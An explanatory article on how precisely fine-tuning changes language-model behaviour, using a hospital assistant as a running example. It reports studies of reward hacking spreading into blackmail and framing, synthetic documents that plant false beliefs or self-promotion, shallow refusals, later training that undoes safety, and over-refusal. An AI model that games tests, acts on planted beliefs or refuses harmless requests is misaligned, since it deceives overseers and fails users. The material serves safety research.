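# How precisely fine-tuning can control what a language model does

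## What is fine-tuning, and what would precise control mean?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks to change how it behaves. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text to give the model broad knowledge but no settled way of answering. Fine-tuning then makes it an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a format or declines certain requests. Early recipes began with about ten thousand example answers and later ones with about a million, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

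Fine-tuning clearly changes a model's behaviour, but it is much less clear whether it can change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Direct Preference Optimization* that precise control is difficult because pretraining doesn't specify which of the many habits in its data the model should adopt.

Suppose a hospital runs a chat assistant on its website and wants it to refuse questions about how much of a prescription medicine a patient should take. The assistant should still explain what the medicine is for, and the rest of its behavior should stay the same.

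### Weights, tokens and loss

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers that determine this calculation are called the model's weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

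Weights stay the same whatever text the model processes. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a particular text. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer uses the weights to turn that list into a new one. Prompts with similar meanings tend to produce similar activations.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The gradient measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A gradient step moves all the trainable weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The step's size depends on a setting called the learning rate, which is typically ten to a hundred times smaller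 in supervised fine-tuning than in pretraining.

The trouble for precision starts here, because the model has no separate set of weights for each behaviour. The same matrices process a question about warfarin, a blood thinner, and a question about the hospital car park. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, give a formula for what one step on one token does to the model's confidence in another:

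$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_o \mid s_o),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid s_u) \big\rangle$$

Here $u$ is the training example, with correct token $y_u$ after the text $s_u$, and $o$ is another prediction that isn't being trained. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probabilities and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The angle brackets multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. If the sum is positive, training on $u$ raises the probability the model gives $o$, and if it is negative, training lowers it. The probability stays the same only if the sum is zero. The formula is an approximation for a single small step, and a real training run takes many steps.

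Suppose the hospital trains the model to refuse the question "How much warfarin should I take?" The question "How much water should I drink?" shares most of its words. In the more detailed version of Ren and colleagues' formula, the effect on another prompt grows with the number of shared tokens and the similarity of the activations, so the model probably becomes more likely to refuse the water question too. Developers call this fault over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also treats it as a shift in the answer to one prompt caused by training on another, but it analyzes only the first token of the answer to keep the calculation manageable.

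### Three training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers word by word. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, the loss is the cross-entropy summed over the tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the part of the answer before token $t$. The tokens of the prompt usually do not count, so the model learns to write answers and not questions. An online shop might use this method to turn customers' emails into a fixed three-line record of order number, product and complaint. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, lists output in a specific format among the tasks that suit it best. The loss has no term for what the developer wanted from an example, however. In a refusal, "I'm sorry" counts token for token as much as the words that say what the assistant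 will not do.

In preference training the data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A bank could show its staff two draft replies to a complaint and ask which is kinder. The older route trains a separate reward model to predict such choices and then trains the language model against it. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model and uses one loss:

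$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The gain $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an answer has become during training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start, both gains are 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer's gain rises relative to the rejected one's.

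The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the preferred reply can become less likely as long as the rejected one drops faster. Lambert describes a variant that adds an ordinary supervised term to prevent this. The formula also doesn't separate the reason for a preference from other differences between the answers. If the kinder replies are mostly the longer ones, the bank is training for length as well.

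Reinforcement learning dispenses with example answers. The model produces its own, a program or a reward model scores them, and those that score well become more likely. School arithmetic is the simplest case, since a short program can compare the final number with the right one. A learned reward is less dependable, because training may push the model towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, a danger that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for adding a penalty:

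$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ over the model's own answers. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities differ from another's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and its value depends on which model comes first. Say the hospital's assistant refused 1% of dose questions before training and refuses 50% after it. If we count only "refuse" and "answer" as outcomes, the divergence of the new model from the old is 1.61, while the divergence of the old from the new is 0.64. The penalty uses the first order, so it grows large when the new model often gives answers that the original would hardly ever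 have given. In practice, nobody can sum over all possible answers, so the software takes the answers the new model has just written and compares their log-probabilities under the two models, token by token.

The setting $\beta$ determines how far the model can drift for each unit of reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, perfect training would multiply each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescale the results to total 1. If refusing a dose question earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and the model again starts out refusing 1% of the time, this would raise the refusal rate to 7% with $\beta = 0.5$, 60% with $\beta = 0.2$, and 99.6% with $\beta = 0.1$. A strong penalty (a large $\beta$) protects the model's other habits partly by limiting the change that the hospital wants.

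In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote itself. Engineers call this data on-policy, because "policy" is the field's word for the model being trained. Strictly, the term covers only text from the model's current state, but Lambert notes that in preference training people also use it for text from the version that training started from. Answers written by people or by another model are off-policy.

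The distinction matters for precision because a model's own answers were already fairly likely, so training on them keeps each update close to its existing behavior, whereas an outside example can be arbitrarily far from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning damaged older abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did at the same performance on the new task. Supervised training on answers from the reinforcement-learning model gave the same trade-off between new and old abilities as reinforcement learning, so the algorithm itself was not the cause.

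### Training a small add-on

All three objectives can update every weight in the model, which takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ that turns incoming activations $x$ into outgoing activations $h$, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

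$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so each has 32,768 weights. Together they have 65,536, or 0.39% of the original. The general count is the rank times the sum of the matrix's two sides, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates with the same width and rank. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged before the first training step. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, with add-ons to only some of the matrices, the file that holds the change shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

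*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. It learned less only when the dataset was very large. A rank-1 add-on for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, still has 3 million weights. Thinking Machines' run on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each and one bit of information per attempt, supplied about 320,000 bits, less than the add-on could hold.

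Training only a few weights does not make the change in behaviour narrow, though. The term $BAx$ applies to every text that passes through the model, whatever its subject. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves that fitting a handful of new examples must alter the output on other inputs by at least a certain amount if those inputs are sensitive to the same directions of change in the weights, and that keeping the change small does not by itself prevent this. The experiments covered linear and simple non-linear models, not language models, and the guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows. The result is a reason to measure side effects rather than assume that a small update has none.

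### Four tests of precision

"Precise" can mean several things, and a training run can be precise in one sense and clumsy in another. Four questions separate them:

1. Does the target behaviour, the one that the training is meant to change, appear?
2. Does it appear everywhere it should?
3. Does anything else change?
4. Does the change last under later training or unusual prompts?

The hospital can most easily check whether the behaviour appears. It holds some dose questions out of the training data and counts how many the model refuses. Supervised training on a few hundred refusals would very likely pass this test, but reinforcement learning with the strong penalty above, which ends at 7%, would fail, although it might disturb little else.

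Coverage is harder, because the held-back questions usually resemble the training questions, while patients also ask in Spanish or mention the dose in the last line of a long message about something else. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues that shows how badly a trained skill can fail to carry over. They trained a model to follow a route through city streets using compass directions, then tested it with left and right. Before this training, the model got 80.8% of the left-and-right steps correct. Supervised fine-tuning lowered that to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

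Spillover is any change outside the target that the same training causes. After training on the hospital's few hundred refusals, the assistant could well pass the check on dose questions but also refuse to say what warfarin is for or how much water to drink. Adding similar but harmless questions with normal answers to the training data might fix that and still leave the Spanish questions uncovered. Spillover need not resemble the target at all. Researchers doubt the precision of fine-tuning mainly because of emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

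Nobody can test every other behaviour, so a single number that could stand in for those tests would be useful. KL divergence is the leading candidate. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, measured it between the original and the fine-tuned model, using only prompts from the new task, and found that it predicted the loss of older abilities. Lambert gives the fit as an $R^2$ of 0.96, which means the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing*, by Chen and colleagues (2025), found a much weaker link across its own models, methods and datasets, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. A larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. Much of the evidence in *RL's Razor* came from synthetic tasks, so the lower figure is probably the safer guide to ordinary use. The divergence is also an average over prompts, so it may barely move if the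 model changes its answer to one prompt in ten thousand, however dangerous the new answer is.

Durability is whether the trained behavior persists after the developer has finished. The assistant may refuse every plain dose question but answer one inside a request for a short story. Or the hospital may fine-tune it again next year to book appointments, using examples in which it always does what the patient asks, and find that the refusals have weakened. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found that later training could undo the refusals of four open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Repairs were often only partial and made the models somewhat less useful in general.

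## Which behaviours can the common methods change, and which do they miss?

Besides setting refusal rules like the hospital's, developers fine-tune models to change their tone, improve a skill, add facts or instil values, and the same methods work far better for some of these than for others. Training generally works best when the model already does what the developer wants some of the time, and works poorly when it has to override something the model learned thoroughly in pretraining.

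### Format and tone

Format and tone are the easiest behaviours to change. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from forums such as Stack Exchange and wrote most of the rest themselves, in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. On 300 prompts, human raters judged the model's answer equal to GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and they generally preferred its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. The model could hold a conversation even though none of the 1,000 examples was one, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at this.

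Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which of its many formats to use with people. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, still calls this the dominant view and cites measurements in which supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the probabilities of stylistic words.

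The LIMA experiment was a fairly easy test, though, and easier than a test of skills, because raters who compare two chat answers see a good deal of style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that light methods can achieve part of alignment, and leave open how much of alignment is superficial.

### Skills and reasoning

The hypothesis is hard to test while "knowledge" and "format" stay vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length in bits:

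$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use a model with weights $\theta$. The program might contain compressed training examples, a LoRA add-on or a prompt. According to the hypothesis, many tasks need a very long program if it is written from scratch, but only a short one if it can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked. The length of the shortest one they found is an upper limit on the minimum.

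They tried school arithmetic, translation and instruction following on models with 3 to 32 billion weights. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance. But a model fresh from pretraining often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best scores, while the same model needed far less after its developer's full fine-tuning. So the ability was available after pretraining, but hard to bring out. This partly answers critics such as Lambert, who pointed out that scores on many tasks keep rising with much more fine-tuning than the hypothesis seems to allow.

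The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. A 151-kilobyte change may take an enormous amount of computing to discover.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning probably makes useful habits common that were rare in the model before. Thinking Machines counts one bit of information per attempt, so the 5.3 million attempts that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason this way supplied about 660 kilobytes. That seems too little to teach a model mathematics from nothing. In Thinking Machines' own runs on maths problems, models began to write longer chains of reasoning, backtrack and check their work. Its analysis also implies that a model learns nothing if it never earns a reward, so something other than the reinforcement learning has to produce the first successes.

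That limits where reinforcement learning can start much more than where it can end, because each success changes what the model tries next. The word "superficial" describes the amount of information fairly well, but it understates the size of the gains.

### What a new skill costs

Learning a new skill can damage a model's older ones, and *RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning does less of this damage than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They did dozens of runs with different settings, some using supervised fine-tuning and others using reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. For the language models, they measured how much of the old performance remained on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge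 and programming, at each level of the new skill.

The two methods differed most in maths, where even a small improvement from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in scores on the old tasks, while reinforcement learning barely changed those scores.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and also pushes it away from wrong ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a version on the chemistry task that only reinforced correct answers, and it preserved old abilities about as well as the full method. A preference method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. These results count against the explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025), who attributed the benefit to the wrong answers.

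The 0.96 fit between KL divergence and forgetting comes from a toy task with small images of digits and clothes. For the language models, the fit was 0.71, meaning that KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. That is closer to the 27% in *Retaining by Doing*, though still well above it. On the toy task, several measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation.

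Because LoRA trains so few weights, it might be expected to protect old abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) found that it does so better than full fine-tuning, but also learns less. The paper compared the two methods on programming and maths, using about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of plain text in another. The weaker learning is compatible with the Thinking Machines result, since 20 billion tokens may well exceed what the add-on can hold.

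LoRA's effects depend heavily on its settings. In Thinking Machines' runs, which covered ranks from 1 to 512, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Add-ons to the attention layers alone, which carry information between tokens, learned less even with as many trainable weights. A developer who kept the learning rate from full fine-tuning could see very little change in other behaviour and attribute this to LoRA's precision, when the model had just learned less.

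Thinking Machines measured only learning, so its experiments don't show whether LoRA still forgets less when it learns as much as full fine-tuning. Theoretical work that the company cites gives reason to doubt it. According to that work, LoRA applied to all the layers gives nearly the same products of gradients as full fine-tuning early in training, and Ren and colleagues' formula uses these products to describe how training on one token affects another. The two methods should therefore disturb other behaviour in much the same way, at least at the start. LoRA's saving in computing is more certain, since each training pass takes slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic that full fine-tuning needs.

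A drop in an old score may also mean that the ability has become harder to reach, not that it has gone.

### Refusing one class of requests

How to refuse is a matter of format and is easier to teach a model than when to refuse. Zhou and colleagues included just 13 prompts with harmful content in their 1,000 training examples, which was enough to teach the model the manner of refusing but not to make it refuse reliably when it should. The trained model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit.

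It is hard to know when to refuse because some harmless requests resemble harmful ones. An analyst may ask for a summary of public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, while someone else asks how to cause one. Training a model to refuse the second request can make it refuse the first too, as with the warfarin and water questions.

We can think of the model as giving each prompt a suspicion score and refusing everything above a cutoff. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, lowering the cutoff makes the model refuse more of both. To answer fewer harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones, the model has to separate the two groups better. A developer who reports only the rate of harmful answers could get a perfect result from a model that refuses everything.

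Current figures for both come from a company report, Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026). Scale built the training data and the tests, and ran the evaluation itself. It trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, and tested it on 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes. Lower scores are better on both halves:

| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, reasoning before it answers | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
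|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | no added refusals |
| After further stages, including DPO | 15.3 | 12.5% |

The supervised stage used a mix of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, and it seems to have improved the model's ability to tell them apart. The later stages lowered the risk further, but at least part of that gain seems to come from a lower cutoff for refusing. If the over-refusal score is a simple share of the 500 harmless prompts, the model refused about 22 more of them at the end.

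Having the model reason before answering lowered the risk score more than training did. Without reasoning, training reduced the score from 56.4 to 38.1, while turning reasoning on in the untrained model reduced it to 25.8.

Scale AI got a cleaner result with a narrower target, using reinforcement learning to make another Nemotron model decline requests to profile people, such as flagging which job candidates were probably foreign-born. After training, the model declined 59% of such requests, up from 8%, and 54% of those in two areas that the training data left out, tenant screening and enforcement. Each request had a lawful version with the profiling removed, and the model still completed 99.8% of those. On a separate benchmark, it refused slightly more harmless requests than before.

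Spillover was therefore low, but coverage was poor, with about four in ten profiling requests still getting through. The low spillover may be partly due to the test, which made each harmless twin by removing the profiling from a request. That leaves a clear difference between the two, whereas someone disguising a dangerous request tries to make it look just like a harmless one.

### Single facts

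Suppose the hospital's pharmacy moves, and the developer trains the assistant on the new address. If fine-tuning mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining, this training should work poorly, and in its simple form it does.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S could already give correctly. They asked it about each fact many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then trained it on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

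The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had learned them, it got more *other* facts wrong. A straight line fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ and $U$ are the fractions of the training set that are known examples the model has learned so far and unknown examples it has learned so far, and accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on separate test questions. If half the training examples are known and half are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known examples and 36.4% when it has learned all the examples.

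In the extreme case, the dataset contained only unknown facts. When training stopped early, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions it had known best, but this fell to 55.8% when training continued until it could reproduce every example. Stopping early prevents most of the damage, but largely because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a likely cause from earlier work, in which names that a model had just learned as answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

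Fine-tuning can also teach a model a fact that it can recall in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings. For facts like this one, with the description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, the correct name was no more probable than a random one when the prompt gave the description. Larger models and a larger dataset didn't help, although a model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt.

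The loss function makes this failure less surprising, because it rewards the model for predicting the name after the description, but not the description after the name. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports far better results on reversed questions when models are trained on each text both forwards and backwards, with the words within each name kept in their original order.

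### Facts through many documents

A more thorough remedy is to surround the fact with the kind of text it would have had in pretraining. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 24 false facts, chosen because a false fact has to displace a true one. For each fact, the researchers described a world in which it was true. A language model turned that description into 40,000 documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, then criticised and revised them. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result with LoRA.

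One false fact used in training was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. The trained model used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and kept to it when a second model argued against it over four turns. Putting the same false fact in a system prompt also changed the model's answers, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout.

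The effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and writing the full 40,000 cost $16 to $80 per fact, depending on the model that wrote them. For questions that depended on the fact indirectly, the variety of the documents mattered more than their number. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on indirect ones. Variety probably also explains why the method avoids the reversal curse, since varied documents present a fact from many directions.

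The probability the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in the method's success on most tests. The method was weakest on implausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems, but correctly marked it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

The change is not always narrow. Slocum and colleagues found that the fact came up in answers to distantly related questions. The web pages reduced this, as did a marker at the start of each document that the model was given as input but not trained to produce. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to give models hidden habits, such as self-promotion, and then asked about people and companies that the documents never mentioned. Qwen3-14B's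 estimate of the chance that Harry Potter was real rose from 1% before training to 55% after.

The model's preferences also became less definite. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of items and scored each pair as $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the probability of choosing the first item. A score of 0 means the model was equally likely to choose either item, and a score of 1 means it was certain to choose one of them. The average score fell from 0.65 to 0.33.

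Nutter and colleagues blame the timing of this training, which developers usually run on a finished chat model, where it interferes with earlier fine-tuning. They propose training the add-on on the original pretrained model and then attaching it to the chat model. With this method, the figure for Harry Potter was 25%. In a separate test on five false facts, the method avoided 73% of the drift towards treating made-up things as real, though the model adopted the false facts a little less strongly (82 against 93 out of 100). The marker on the documents also removed much of the drift but weakened the intended habits.

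In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid a new training run for each fact. They trained one model on documents about up to 10,000 facts, placing a tag that stated the relevant fact before each document. The model learned to treat whatever the tag stated as true. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the share of answers that used the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%. The model also distinguished real things from invented ones better than models trained on one fact each. However, it gave up the facts more easily under pressure, so the method is easier to use but instils beliefs somewhat less deeply.

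### Broad values

If documents can teach a model a fact, they might also change its attitudes. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, which means earning the reward by cheating, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can run. Models that learn to cheat can become dishonest or harmful in other tasks. Jose and Stastny asked whether a model that saw cheating as acceptable would avoid this effect.

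Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model appeared to adopt this attitude. It spoke well of reward hacking, held its position in debate and was more approving of its own cheating. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which rewarded cheating. Across ten measures of misconduct, including blackmail and framing a colleague, scores averaged between 0.37 and 0.55 in runs with the documents and between 0.25 and 0.36 in runs without them, so the documents made the misconduct worse.

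Telling the model during the coding exercise that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misconduct, but using documents to train much the same attitude into it did not. Jose and Stastny think this is because the documents had to break an existing association between cheating and bad conduct, which is harder than forming a new one. Results from documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances support this explanation, since models trained on them showed those stances after learning to cheat.

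Other evidence on values is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that the effects of such documents often disappeared with further training. Nutter and colleagues cite several recent studies in which training on documents before the main fine-tuning helped good behaviour carry over to new situations. Jose and Stastny used a finished chat model, so training on the documents too late may explain part of their result. Even so, a model's answers about its values poorly predicted how later training would affect it, and a short coding exercise changed its behaviour more widely than intended.

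| Target | Supervised examples | Preference training or reinforcement learning | Many synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and tone | Strong with about 1,000 good examples | Works, but can also train incidental features such as length | Not the usual tool |
| Skill at a task | Learns, often at the expense of older skills | Reinforcement learning forgets little, but needs some early successes | Not tested here |
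| Refusing a class of requests | Teaches the manner quickly; mixed data help with the boundary | Larger gains, with more over-refusal or incomplete coverage | Not tested here |
| Single facts | Slow, often one-directional, and harmful to other facts | Poor fit, since the model must first produce the fact to be rewarded | Strong for plausible facts; can blur real and invented things |
| Broad values | Little direct evidence | Can shift conduct widely by accident | Changes stated attitudes; later behaviour is unpredictable |

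## Does fine-tuning remove an ability or only hide it?

When fine-tuning stops a model from doing something, it may have destroyed the ability, or it may have left the ability in the weights and changed only when the model uses it. Suppose the hospital discovers that its assistant can recite a former patient's date of birth, and trains it to stop. The assistant no longer gives the date in either case, but the difference matters when someone trains the model again or asks in a way the hospital didn't foresee.

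The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the date is no longer in the weights, the model should need as much training to relearn it as a model that never saw it, and the date should not be recoverable from its activations. If the date is still in the weights, a little retraining should bring it back, perhaps even retraining on other patients' dates. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, might also find the date although the model never writes it.

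### Small changes on top of intact abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested these predictions on small models whose abilities they had chosen. They pretrained a model to count how often a letter occurred in a string, usually the letter a and hardly ever b. Then they fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The model could get every answer right by counting a and adding one, and it seems to have learned to do that. It soon failed when asked to count a, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability, and a probe could still read the number of a's from the activations.

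Jain and colleagues called this kind of small addition a wrapper. Their retraining results were more mixed. Models relearned to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining. If b had been rare, they needed about 3,000 steps, which isn't much better than the 4,500 needed by a model that had never learned to count a.

The researchers also took models that write short children's stories, trained them not to write plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. With one recipe, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps. A comparison model whose pretraining data contained no twists also started at 12%, presumably because the automatic judge made mistakes, but it reached only 31%. The percentages fluctuate (with another recipe, the share went from 88% to 50% and then to 75%), but after 30 steps all six versions had a higher share than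 the comparison model.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of GPT-2 medium. They found weights that made insults and swear words more likely when active. They then fine-tuned the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless texts, which cut its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic weights hardly changed, but many tiny shifts across the layers moved the incoming activations away from the values that used to trigger them. The researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating those weights.

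This account turned out to be incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four models to their activations after DPO and left everything else as it was before DPO. That reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts in all the neurons of the same type, about half of which moved towards toxicity and half away from it. DPO still deleted nothing, but the change was spread too widely to find by inspecting a few neurons.

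Supervised fine-tuning has a similar effect. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the overall geometry of activations barely changed after training, but many of the interpretable features inside them shifted. Features for computer code changed even when the training was unrelated to programming.

The wrapper idea has also held up for reasoning, a more useful skill than counting letters. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a model that had learned to reason by training repeatedly on the same solutions. After later training on answers without reasoning, its median response was 103 tokens, against 1,294 for a model that had seen each solution once, and its accuracy fell too. Nudging it to reason recovered little of the loss, but twenty updates of further training closed 97% of the gap. This met the condition the researchers had set in advance for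 dropping their claim that the model had lost more than a habit, and they dropped it. They add that without those updates, the reasoning is gone in practice.

### Refusals and the first few words

Safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their original versions on harmful requests. The KL divergence between them was high for the first few tokens of the answer and much lower after that. Even a model without safety training usually went on to refuse once its answer began with an apology. Safety training could therefore work mostly by making apologetic openings likely, while barely changing what the model would write after any other opening. Qi and colleagues think this helps explain why later fine-tuning can undo refusals so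 quickly and at negligible cost.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the effect to how a model continues its own text. Suppose the original model gives "I'm sorry" a probability of 0.01 at the start of an answer, but gives "can't" a probability of 0.9 after "I'm sorry, but I". The loss is 4.6 on the opening and only 0.11 on "can't". Training therefore changes the model little at that word, even though the training example contains a full refusal.

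Newer methods can also change later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found that the trained model diverged strongly from the original throughout its answers to safety prompts, but only slightly on general prompts. Shallow refusals therefore result from the usual training recipes, and developers can avoid them to some extent.

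Models also seem to detect harm internally at points where they no longer act on it. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the signal that a text is harmful grows clearer as the answer gets longer. Fine-tuning can similarly hide good behaviour. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) studied models that had become less safe after training in reasoning, and restored their safe behaviour by removing components related to reasoning, so the safeguards were still present.

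### How unlearning works, and how to test it

Unlearning is training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge or an ability. The simplest version turns ordinary training round. The developer collects texts that the model should forget and other texts that it should keep, then trains on both with one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

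Each step raises the error on the first set and keeps it low on the second, and $\alpha$ determines how much the second set counts. For the hospital, the first set would contain sentences with the patient's date of birth, and the second might contain ordinary medical text.

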